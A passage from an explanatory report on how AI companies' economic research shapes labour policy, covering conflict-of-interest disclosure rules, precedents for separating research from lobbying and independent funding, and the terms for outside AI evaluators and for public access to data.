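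The statement is the clearest case of company economists helping to set an agenda, though they did not do it alone. Its claim that AI may become radically more powerful makes the companies that sell it look good, but Acemoglu signed despite his long skepticism of such claims. A company seeking to avoid rules would also not obviously want the statement's call to steer AI. The day after the statement came out, House Democrats held a listening session on AI with jobs on the agenda, though they had presumably planned it earlier.

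### OpenAI at the central bankers' forum

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, spoke with Philip Lane, the European Central Bank's chief economist, at the bank's annual summer forum in Sintra, Portugal, held from June 29 to July 1, 2026. Bloomberg's *AI won’t be substitute for human workers, OpenAI economist says* (2026) reported his argument that a task's exposure to AI does not mean that AI will replace the person doing it. Chatterji's father, also an economist, had a job that was very exposed to the personal computer in 1985, and the computer made him more productive.

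Chatterji's general point is sound, and the Senate staff would have produced a better estimate by taking it into account. His other example, that software development jobs had not shrunk as much as people predicted, was weaker. That may be right for the occupation as a whole, but one of the studies the White House cited had found employment falling among the youngest developers.

Central bankers had taken up AI without Chatterji's prompting. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve gave a speech in February, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), and Lane gave one in March, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026). At the forum, AI came into "just about every conversation," according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). This gave Chatterji an advantage, because he could offer an interpretation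 to people who had already decided that the subject mattered.

The ECB also had its own evidence. Its researchers had said earlier in the year that they saw no sign of job cuts, and Lane cited the bank's surveys of firms and consumers when he described how quickly Europeans were adopting AI. With these surveys, the bank could check some of what the company's economist said. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the bank changed a decision because of him.

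### The Federal Reserve task force

In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named Chad Jones, who had recently joined Anthropic, to lead a task force with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Asha Sharma, the Microsoft executive who runs Xbox. The task force was to assess the economic impact of AI and other new technologies and report to the committee that sets American interest rates. Axios' *Marc Andreessen and former Walmart CEO are among the new Fed task force leaders* (2026) reported that recommendations were due by the end of the year.

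The announcement accurately described Jones as a Stanford professor "currently on leave at Anthropic," but others shortened the description. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, introduced him as a Stanford economist in its article *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. At a Senate hearing on July 15, Raphael Warnock of Georgia asked the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, whether the task force would include anyone who represented workers. Warsh replied that one member was an academic, meaning Jones.

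In August, six senators recounted that exchange in their *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (Office of Senator Warnock, 2026). They pointed out that all three leaders had financial ties to the AI industry and asked Warsh to add people who had none and could speak for workers.

Jones has a conflict of interest because he works for Anthropic, whose products the task force is assessing. Anthropic's description of him as an independent expert may be true in the sense that he does not speak for the company, but that does not remove the conflict. He is the best qualified of the three. According to FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026), Warsh told the hearing that Jones had studied how technology shocks affect labor markets, "both the good and the bad." Warsh added that he and 18 colleagues would make the decisions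 and had outsourced only "a bunch of thinking."

One Anthropic economist on a mixed panel would be easy to defend. Warsh had said he wanted each task force to include people who might disagree, but these three all have a stake in the conclusion that AI is powerful and productive. In the telephone cases, regulators learned a good deal from rival companies with opposite interests, and the senators were asking for something similar.

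The task force's conclusion could affect interest rates. Suppose officials think the economy can grow 2 percent a year without causing inflation, and spending is growing at 3 percent. They would lean toward raising rates. If the task force persuaded them that AI had lifted the sustainable growth rate to 3 percent, the same spending would give them no reason to raise rates, which would benefit companies that borrow to build data centers. Heavy investment in data centers can also push prices up before productivity rises, so a finding that AI is important would not automatically lead to lower rates. Still, an interest-rate decision is the binding decision that a company economist's estimate is most likely to enter soon, and it would not be a rule on AI companies.

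### The text of the rules

The binding rules on frontier AI firms deal with safety and draw little on labor economics. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, before Anthropic published its first Economic Index. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. California's 2025 law on frontier models also identifies them by computing power, and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Jobs and productivity do not determine who must comply with either law. The main bills before Congress are also about safety.

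AI companies' economic research could become decisive if a legislature took up proposals that depend on it, such as Anthropic's unemployment thresholds or a tax on automation. Lawmakers would then have to decide how to count the jobs AI had replaced, and the exposure scores built on Claude or ChatGPT would be the obvious measures to use.

Some influence would not appear in any document. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has said he would never work for a large technology company, told Tiku that a friend on Capitol Hill had claimed lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. The claim is secondhand, and nobody has measured the preference. Companies can also influence officials not to write a rule, which leaves no text to check for mistakes. Lawmakers say they want more data before they act on jobs, but the data companies publish most often come from people who are still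 using AI at work. Officials who delayed a rule because those data showed no job losses could be wrong even if nobody had misled them.

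## Disclosure rules and the right to publish

Chad Jones's institute at Stanford broke no rule when it announced his Federal Reserve post and described him only as a Stanford economist, because economists' disclosure rules cover little besides academic papers.

### What economists must disclose

The American Economic Association (AEA), the main US professional society for economists, adopted its disclosure rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Kate Conlow, who has written on economists' ethics in the Arizona State Law Journal, says the profession had lost credibility because several academics who shaped financial policy were also working for firms that benefited from it.

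The AEA's *Disclosure Policy* requires anyone who submits an article to one of its journals to name each interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years. An interested party is any person or group with a financial, ideological or political stake related to the article. Fees, retainers, grants and in-kind support, such as access to data, all count. Authors must also list any position as an officer, director or board member of an organization with such a stake, and report the same ties for partners and close relatives. They must disclose whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before it circulated.

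The AEA's *Disclosure Examples* require an author to report a company's review even if the company only checks that the paper reveals nothing confidential. The rules on past jobs are looser. An author who left an oil company ten years ago can write about the environment without disclosing that job, although the AEA advises against leaving it out. If an author breaks the policy, the journal can withdraw its acceptance or post a public note on the published article.

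The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) has similar rules for its working papers. Its *Research Dissemination Disclosure Policy* (2020) suggests a threshold of $10,000 a year for each relationship. An economist who earned $4,000 a year from one company for three years would therefore exceed the AEA's threshold but not the NBER's, though the NBER tells authors to use judgment when small payments add up. It also lets them describe a client without naming it ("a hedge fund," for example) unless the research bears specifically on that firm. The policy has no item on a right of review.

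An outside economist in OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange who submitted a paper to an AEA journal would have to report the grant, the data access and OpenAI's review, but an economist who left an AI company four years ago would not have to mention that job.

Competition law has a broader but weaker rule. The Academic Society for Competition Law, the largest international body for scholars in that field, updated its disclosure declaration in 2025. Two of the drafters, Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti, told ProMarket's Andy Shi that members must disclose their funding and that the guidelines cover talks, interviews and social media as well as papers. The society encourages members to ask conference organizers for a round of disclosures before presentations begin, and suggests that journal editors and referees disclose their own ties. It does not bar funded work, and it can't compel journals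 or universities to follow its suggestions. Monti surveyed practice around the world and found that very few jurisdictions had any disclosure rules.

### What escapes the rules

The AEA can enforce its disclosure rules only on people who want to publish in its journals. It urges economists to apply the same principles in op-eds, broadcasts, and testimony to legislators and agencies, but it sets no penalty for those who don't. Its list of these settings does not include court briefs.

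Reports for the government can also escape disclosure rules. In 2021 the US Department of Agriculture commissioned academic economists to study beef packing, where four companies control 85 percent of processing. Conlow writes that their 200-page report largely played down the companies' market power, and that several contributors had ties to the industry. Those ties do not prove the report wrong, but she argues that agencies should check for conflicts of interest before hiring anyone.

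Grants to institutions are harder to classify because the AEA and the NBER ask what each author received. If a company gives $2 million to a university center and the center pays the author's salary, the author could reasonably conclude that the company paid them nothing. Qualcomm gave its $2.9 million to the antitrust institute that Joshua Wright ran. The Tufts center that estimates drug costs publishes a list of its funders, but few people who read its $2.6 billion estimate in a newspaper will look for the list.

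Some AI research appears at computer science conferences, where disclosure rules may be looser. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) noted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading society for research on language software, did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, and suggested adding a checkbox to the submission form.

None of these rules cover company reports and blog posts. Readers can usually see who the employer is, but not who approved the text, which results the company held back, or whether the outside experts it cites also work for it. Anton Korinek, for example, worked for Anthropic when it cited his papers in its policy framework.

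### What disclosure achieves

Barrios and colleagues found in a survey that a data provider's right to review a paper cut trust in it by about half, much more than the average conflict of interest did. They estimate that such a paper is worth only 42 percent as much as one without a conflict.

The 12 percent rise in trust when the provider had waived the right came almost entirely from economists. Trust rose by 19 percent among the leading economists, 23 percent among the others and 3 percent among the general public, the last too small to distinguish from zero. A waiver therefore mostly reassures people who know what a data agreement is, and a legislator or a reporter may not notice it. The survey did not distinguish between companies that can block a paper and those that only check it for customers' names. Readers would probably worry less about the latter.

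Disclosure can't help much if readers doubt that economists disclose conflicts adequately. Among the economists surveyed, 78 percent said their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2 percent said the same of economists in general. Barrios and colleagues blame weak enforcement, since journals rarely punish inadequate disclosure.

It is also unclear whether researchers act on disclosures. Medical articles with disclosed industry ties tend to get more citations, perhaps because companies work with better researchers. Leuz and colleagues tried to remove this effect in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* by tracking citations to authors' earlier work after a journal's new policy revealed their ties. Those citations fell. Economists say they discount conflicted work, but Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and other papers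 in two leading economics journals.

If readers discounted all in-house research equally, an economist whose employer made no changes to the paper would lose as much trust as one whose employer rewrote it. The right discount also depends heavily on the method. Barrios and colleagues pooled medical studies and found that industry sponsorship multiplied the odds of a significant result by 22.4 in observational research, but by only 1.26 in randomized trials. If half of independent studies found a significant result, about 96 percent of sponsored observational studies would, compared with 56 percent of sponsored trials. A single discount would be far too small for the observational studies and too large for the trials.

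Barrios and colleagues want universities, courts and literature reviewers to systematically discount papers with conflicts of interest. Eben told Shi that nobody has a solid enough measure to do this fairly, and Monti said editors should reject papers for being bad, whoever paid for them. They are right that no single number will work yet. But Monti's approach assumes that an editor can see what is wrong with a paper, which is difficult when the data are private.

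Disclosure also does not remove the bias, because an author who discloses a fee has already chosen the question and the method. It can even make people trust a biased expert more, as sometimes happened in experiments by Cain and colleagues cited in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020). *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), a theoretical paper about expert panels, argues that once everyone knows about an expert's conflict, they discount the expert's report but also excuse its slant as predictable, so the expert is penalized less for it. The paper proposes announcing how many panel members lean each way without saying which ones. This could suit a large anonymous panel, but not the Federal Reserve's task force, because everybody knows where its three leaders work.

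### Stronger commitments

A company can give up its right of review by contract. A good data agreement would let it read a draft for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and ask only for the removal of personal data or trade secrets. If it did not reply in time, the researchers could publish. Barrios and colleagues suggest that journals reject papers if the data provider had the right to review them for anything other than confidentiality. They also suggest that journals require authors to publish their data agreements, except perhaps the payment terms. Researchers would then find it easier to refuse a bad contract, because signing it would keep them from publishing in those journals.

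Even this leaves the company in charge of the data. When an academic who had written a commissioned report asked Uber for records for an unpaid, independent study, executives worried about losing editorial control. A senior colleague reassured them that Uber could help frame the study and that "we also decide what data we share with him." In-house economists have no data agreement, and an employer that dislikes their project can assign them another project. For them, the closest equivalent to a data agreement is a published policy on who may delay a paper, for what reasons and for how long, along with a public list of delayed papers.

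Researchers can also register their main outcome, comparison groups and analysis in a public, dated record before they see the results. Otherwise, they have many chances to find an effect by luck. If AI had no effect and a researcher tested 20 occupations separately, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A company could emphasize a false alarm or use the 19 other results to obscure a real effect. Barrios and colleagues suggest that registration is one reason sponsored medical trials show so little bias. Registration is less convincing when the data already exist, as in Anthropic's test for job losses, because nobody can prove that the researcher had not already looked at them.

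A release calendar helps readers notice when results are withheld. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance, so everyone notices if one is missing. An AI company could likewise commit to publishing the same measures on the same four days each year, whatever the results. In Zingales's coin-toss analogy, readers would then know how many tosses there were. The company would also have to specify what each release will contain, because otherwise it could meet every date and quietly drop a table whose results had become unfavorable.

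Depositing code and data lets others check the work. In *Make Research Data Public?* (2010), Robert Moffitt, then editor of the American Economic Review, explained that about 90 percent of economic research already used public data, but it was hard to find out what researchers had done to the data, such as which extreme values they had removed. His journal therefore began to require authors' programs as well as their data. AI companies' records contain private conversations, but the companies can still publish their code and the instructions they gave the model that sorted the messages. An outsider could then see how a request for legal advice was classified as "office work."

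### Separating analysts from bankers

All these commitments depend on the company keeping its promises. Regulators went further in 2003, when they changed how Wall Street banks organized their research.

Banks employed analysts who advised investors on which shares to buy, and investment bankers who earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. A bank that called a company's stock a bad investment might lose that company's business. According to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, banks and brokers at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell recommendation. Investigators found that some bankers evaluated analysts, influenced their pay, and implicitly promised clients favorable research.

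Ten firms settled with federal and state authorities in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. They paid more than $1.4 billion in all and accepted new rules on how analysts and bankers could work together. These translate fairly directly to an AI company's economists and lobbyists:

| Rule for the banks | Possible rule for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Research and investment banking are physically separate departments | Economists work and report outside the lobbying and communications departments |
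| Analysts' pay does not depend on banking revenue or bankers' opinions | Policy staff have no say in economists' pay or promotion |
| Bankers do not decide which companies analysts cover | Policy staff do not choose research questions |
| Analysts do not help win banking business | Economists may brief officials on published findings but do not argue for the company's bills |
| A chaperone attends conversations between analysts and bankers | A lawyer attends when policy staff discuss unpublished findings |

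OpenAI would fail the first rule because Ronnie Chatterji reports to the chief global affairs officer. Anthropic would come closer to meeting it because its economists belong to an in-house think tank, but Jack Clark, who runs the think tank, also argues publicly for AI policies.

### Whether the separation worked

Analysts became less optimistic. Five of the six studies the GAO reviewed on this question found fewer positive recommendations, more negative ones, or both. But the ratio of buy to sell recommendations had already fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003, two months after the settlement. The stock market had crashed, and regulators had imposed milder rules on the whole industry in 2002, so most of that fall can't be attributed to the settlement.

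A comparison between banks gives better evidence. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque 2017) describes a study of recommendations from 1998 to 2009 that measured how much more favorably analysts rated their own bank's clients than other analysts did. After the settlement, this gap shrank by as much as 81 percent at the 12 banks involved. At other large banks, which faced only the industry-wide rules, the bias remained strong.

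Most of the remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and it disappeared as new people replaced them. This suggests that the banks changed their hiring and training, not just their paperwork. But those banks had been publicly shamed and fined, and Larocque and her co-authors think their analysts became more honest because bias had become expensive. An AI company that adopted the rules voluntarily, with no fine and no outside monitor, might see a much smaller effect.

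Separation also had drawbacks. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that recommendations as a whole became less informative after the reforms, and that analysts were still reluctant to be negative about their banks' clients. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016) found that many top-ranked analysts left the business once banking revenue could no longer raise their pay. Some favoritism may have shifted to the "top picks" label, which analysts began to give their best ideas. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that these stocks were more likely to be banking clients, but also that they were better investments than ordinary buy recommendations, so the label did give investors some useful information.

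In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, agreed to end what was left of the settlement, and a court has since approved the change. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) cites a 2015 industry rule that covers the same conflicts. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the industry body that wrote the rule, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*. The rule applies to more than 250 other firms and still forbids bankers to review draft research or influence analysts' pay, but it does not require a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts. Cook also noted that analysts at several settlement banks had improperly sought business in 2014, despite the chaperones. Larocque found that industry rules did little, which is a reason to doubt him, but her data end six years before the 2015 rule.

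Banks' model of separating research analysts from other departments fits AI companies imperfectly. Banks' analysts had customers who wanted accurate advice, but nobody pays an AI company for its labor economics, so the company might close the team if its economists became useless to the policy department. Stock options also give economists a stake in the whole company, which separating departments can't remove.

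### A sample disclosure statement

An invented company, Example AI, might print this at the front of a report on how its chatbot affects jobs:

> Example AI employs all four authors and pays them partly in stock, which could lose value if governments taxed automation. The company is lobbying against such a tax in two states. The economics team chose the question and reports to the head of research. The policy and sales departments first saw the report on the day it came out. The data cover only consumer accounts, not the businesses that build the chatbot into their own software, which provide about 60 percent of the company's revenue. The authors registered their main outcome and comparison groups on March 2, before they received the data. They later merged two occupations, and the appendix gives the results both ways. The legal department had ten days to check the draft for personal data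 and asked the authors to remove two tables. Nobody could delay or block the report for any other reason. The team ran two other analyses of these data. One found that freelance translators earned less, and the company will publish it on June 30. The authors dropped the other because the sample was too small. Two outside economists commented on a draft. The company paid each of them $5,000, and one also holds a research grant from it. The code and the totals for each occupation are public, but users' messages are not.

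The AEA's policy would require the authors to disclose their pay and the legal department's review if they submitted the paper to one of its journals. It would not require them to mention the missing business customers or the translators, which a legislator would probably most want to know about.

Nobody outside the company could check all of this, but the statement would give employees something specific to contradict. OpenAI could answer Tom Cunningham's general complaint about advocacy by pointing to its growing research program. A company would find it harder to answer a former employee who said there had been a third analysis.

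## Independent funding and public access to data

Readers can rely on a disclosure statement like Example AI's only if they trust the company. Other arrangements require less trust because someone outside the company picks the studies, holds the records or decides what to publish. Readers can judge how independent the research is by asking who pays, who chooses the projects, who controls the data and who can block publication.

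### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle engine makers each distrusted exhaust research that the other had funded. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute, and each has since paid about half of its core budget. Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon fired during the Watergate scandal, chaired its first board.

One committee of scientists picks the studies, and a separate committee reviews the finished work and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the commentary with the results, and neither sponsor can block a report, even one that reflects badly on it.

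The institute's best-known work checked research it had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers led by Douglas Dockery published a study of about 8,000 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw records. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

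The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, reran the original calculations, and then tried other methods and extra variables. It found a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants, and its own estimate was 28 percent. It also found that most of the extra risk fell on people with no education beyond high school, and that in the larger study the link with particles weakened once the team accounted for sulfur dioxide. The first researchers had not emphasized either finding.

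The reanalysis took about three years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released. But it ended the suspicion that the researchers had made up or mishandled their data, and it did so without making the participants' records public.

### The tobacco industry's research council

American cigarette makers also promised independent science. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, they announced a research committee in full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers. It later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Like the Health Effects Institute, it had a board of scientists who chose which research to fund. Many grantees did respectable work and published it in good journals.

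But all of the council's money came from cigarette makers. Much of it went to research on the general biology of disease, which the companies could cite for decades as a sign that the harm from smoking was still an open question. The companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" without the scientific board's review, partly to find witnesses for lawsuits and hearings. One researcher, Freddy Homburger, said the council had changed his grant to a contract that let it review his results, and had then pressed him not to use the word "cancer" for tumors in hamsters exposed to smoke. The council closed after the industry's 1998 settlements with the states, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used it in a decades-long fraud.

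A scientific board is not enough, since the council had one. The companies rarely needed to suppress a paper, because they had funded so little work on the question that could hurt them.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let academics study how its platforms affected voters. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. They registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over what the papers concluded, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. As written, these terms are better than those OpenAI has published for its Economic Research Exchange.

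In one three-month experiment, the team showed randomly chosen users the newest posts first instead of using the order set by Meta's algorithm. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. When *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023, Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, cited them as evidence that the company's algorithms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization.

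The project had invited Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to observe it from the inside. He judged the research rigorous, but in *Science* he called the arrangement "independence by permission." Meta's staff handled the raw records and knew how the systems worked, so the academics could not always tell what else they could have requested. Wagner did not think other companies should copy the arrangement.

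Later work supported him. In 2024 another group of researchers reported in *Science* that, around the election, Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm that reduced the misinformation in people's feeds. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and the original result may hold only for those months.

In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers under an earlier program left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. An Italian academic noticed the omission because the figures did not match a report that Facebook had published separately. Without that report, the error might have gone unnoticed for years.

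### The AI companies' funds

| | Who pays | Who chooses the projects | Who controls the data | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and engine makers, about half each | A committee of scientists | The researchers | Neither sponsor |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette makers | A scientific board, with lawyers choosing special projects | The researchers | The council, for work under contract |
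| Meta's election studies | Meta | The academics, within what Meta allowed | Meta | Meta, on privacy or legal grounds |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably the grantees, who run the trials | No terms in the fund's agenda |
| OpenAI Foundation's economics lab | The Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI | The head of the lab | Depends on the project | No terms in the Foundation's plans |

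Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, explains how the company plans to spend the $200 million it pledged in June. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the money will pay for between 7 and 40 projects. Many would test measures from Anthropic's own policy framework, including tax credits that would help its customers. But the agenda also invites studies that a company trying only to protect itself would have left out, on who would end up paying a tax on AI companies' token sales and on income payments for people whose jobs do not come back.

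The projects have an advantage over most research on AI companies' data because they don't depend on Claude's records. A university that runs a wage insurance trial collects its own figures on who found work. Anthropic also prefers partners who will share findings publicly at set points during a project, which would make it harder to withhold a bad result at the end.

The fund will not directly support anything below $1 million, or individuals applying on their own. Anthropic previously offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000, with help using its Economic Index data, but no longer takes applications for them. It says many small grants were hard to manage, which is believable. But a doctoral student would need a small grant to recheck Anthropic's exposure scores, and an organization with a $20 million grant has more to lose by displeasing the company.

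In October the company announced a much larger fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5 percent of its shares if stockholders approve, and its board may add 2 percent for each 50 percent rise in the company's value. The company gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund might address. The plan partly meets Windfall Trust's earlier call for sharing equity, and Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so outsiders may be unable to trace its grants as they can a charitable foundation's.

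The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company but not financially independent of it. It received a 26 percent stake, then valued at $130 billion, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to AI Coachella Valley's *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250M to AI Economic Transition Work* (2026). At that valuation, a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's worth would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by $13 billion, or 52 times the $250 million it has initially committed to economic work. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba's plan for that work, promises money for independent measurement, including public statistics on wages and job changes worldwide. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the Foundation's work on adapting to AI, is also an OpenAI co-founder, according to Fortune (2026). Whatever the funder's motives, better public statistics would make everyone less dependent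 on OpenAI's own data.

The OpenAI Foundation gives the head of its economics lab the power to choose, fund and drop projects, according to its job advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*. It wants the lab to build a field of "AGI-serious" economists, meaning people who take seriously the prospect of AI that can do most valuable work. This preference makes sense because the lab exists to study that prospect, but it also means the money will go mainly to economists who already expect AI to be transformative. A skeptic like Daron Acemoglu would be an unlikely grantee.

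Neither fund has a second funder with opposite interests, which is what made the Health Effects Institute credible. Trade unions or a government department could provide that funding. The companies could also let an outside committee choose the projects, even if no one else contributes money.

### The terms for outside safety evaluators

AI companies have given outsiders more freedom in safety testing than in economics. In October Anthropic let six people from METR, the nonprofit that Tom Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI, use its internal tools much as employees do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for such work, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees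 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's first report under this kind of access, which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, a question economists care about. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and accepted free use of Claude but no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

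METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check much of it. Anthropic said it was keeping secrets from rival developers. But METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it printed a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss. A company that reviews an economist's paper in private can remove the same kind of evidence without readers knowing.

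OpenAI signed up four evaluators in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before they publish. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is one of the four, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on its requests for access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will report which requests OpenAI turned down, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get an unredacted copy.

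Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people were inside OpenAI for four months. The project's most useful term, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so.

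Critics pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought the work of one evaluator, Goodfire, looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

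Others doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, has social ties to Anthropic's employees, and holds no power that Anthropic can't take back. Voluntary access does have that last weakness, and no contract term can fix it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced how the same wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He did not identify a report that these ties had distorted, and a captive evaluator would be unlikely to disclose that its host had removed most of the evidence. The ties could still matter in a less obvious way. People who worry about powerful AI may be quick to accept signs of rapid progress, and Anthropic's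 investors would also welcome evidence that its models are improving twice as fast.

The evaluators' terms have faults, but they are better than the economists' terms. OpenAI could replace the Exchange's review for "appropriate context" with the wording it gave Apollo, and let economists tell readers what OpenAI removed.

### Data that companies cannot withhold

The European Union has gone furthest in making platforms share data. Under its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal records from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides on each request, although the company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.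 That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Act is less useful for studying jobs. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission classes the service as a large platform or search engine, which it was considering for ChatGPT in early 2026. The research must also concern "systemic risks" such as illegal content, threats to elections or harm to children. The Act does not list unemployment as one of these risks, and it probably would not cover the business software that companies would use to replace workers.

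FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate coalition calls for data about AI impact on labor market* describes a US bill that would require companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on how AI had affected their workforces, including job cuts. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in November 2025. It was still in committee in March 2026, and Congress has not passed it.

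The bill would cover the business customers missing from AI companies' usage data, but employers would have to decide what counts as a job lost to AI. A firm that cut 100 call center jobs after installing a chatbot during a slump in sales could honestly report 100, 40 or no jobs lost to AI. New York State added a question about automation to its mass layoff notices in 2025, and in the first months employers almost never said yes. If firms instead reported all job cuts and, separately, when they adopted AI, economists could judge how many of the cuts to attribute to AI.

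Warner, Hawley and other senators also asked the Labor Department and the Census Bureau to add questions on AI to three existing surveys, which cover households, job openings and young people's careers. The Labor Department said it was reviewing the request. A spending law had already encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effect on jobs. The survey of job openings would be the most valuable because it would show reduced hiring. Official statistics can also come under pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

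Payroll records are a faster source of evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for their study of early-career workers, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited. They needed permission from ADP but not from any AI company, and payroll records show a fall in hiring as well as layoffs. But the researchers sorted jobs by exposure using scores from OpenAI's researchers and Anthropic's Economic Index, so any mistakes in those scores carry over into their study.

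In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers on their chatbot use to government records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had almost no average effect on either, and could rule out changes larger than about 1 percent. No AI company had any say in the data. American researchers can use similar wage records at the Census Bureau, but only for approved projects in secure rooms, and the records arrive late.

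### What a regulator would need to rerun the analysis

Outsiders already have the government survey that Anthropic uses in its test for job losses, but not the Claude records behind the test's exposure scores.

To recalculate the scores, a regulator would need a random sample of conversations, including those from businesses that build Claude into their own software. It would also need Anthropic's code, the instructions Claude followed to label each conversation, and the exact version of Claude used, because a newer one might label them differently. The regulator would also need a list of the company's unpublished analyses.

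The scores depend heavily on the labels. In the earlier example, a clerk's occupation scored 60 percent because data entry, half of her work, counted as fully automated. If people were working alongside Claude in half of those data entry conversations, the score would fall to 47.5 percent. A regulator's staff could check the labels by reading 1,000 conversations. If 80 percent of the labels were right, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. At five minutes per conversation, the reading would take one person about two weeks.

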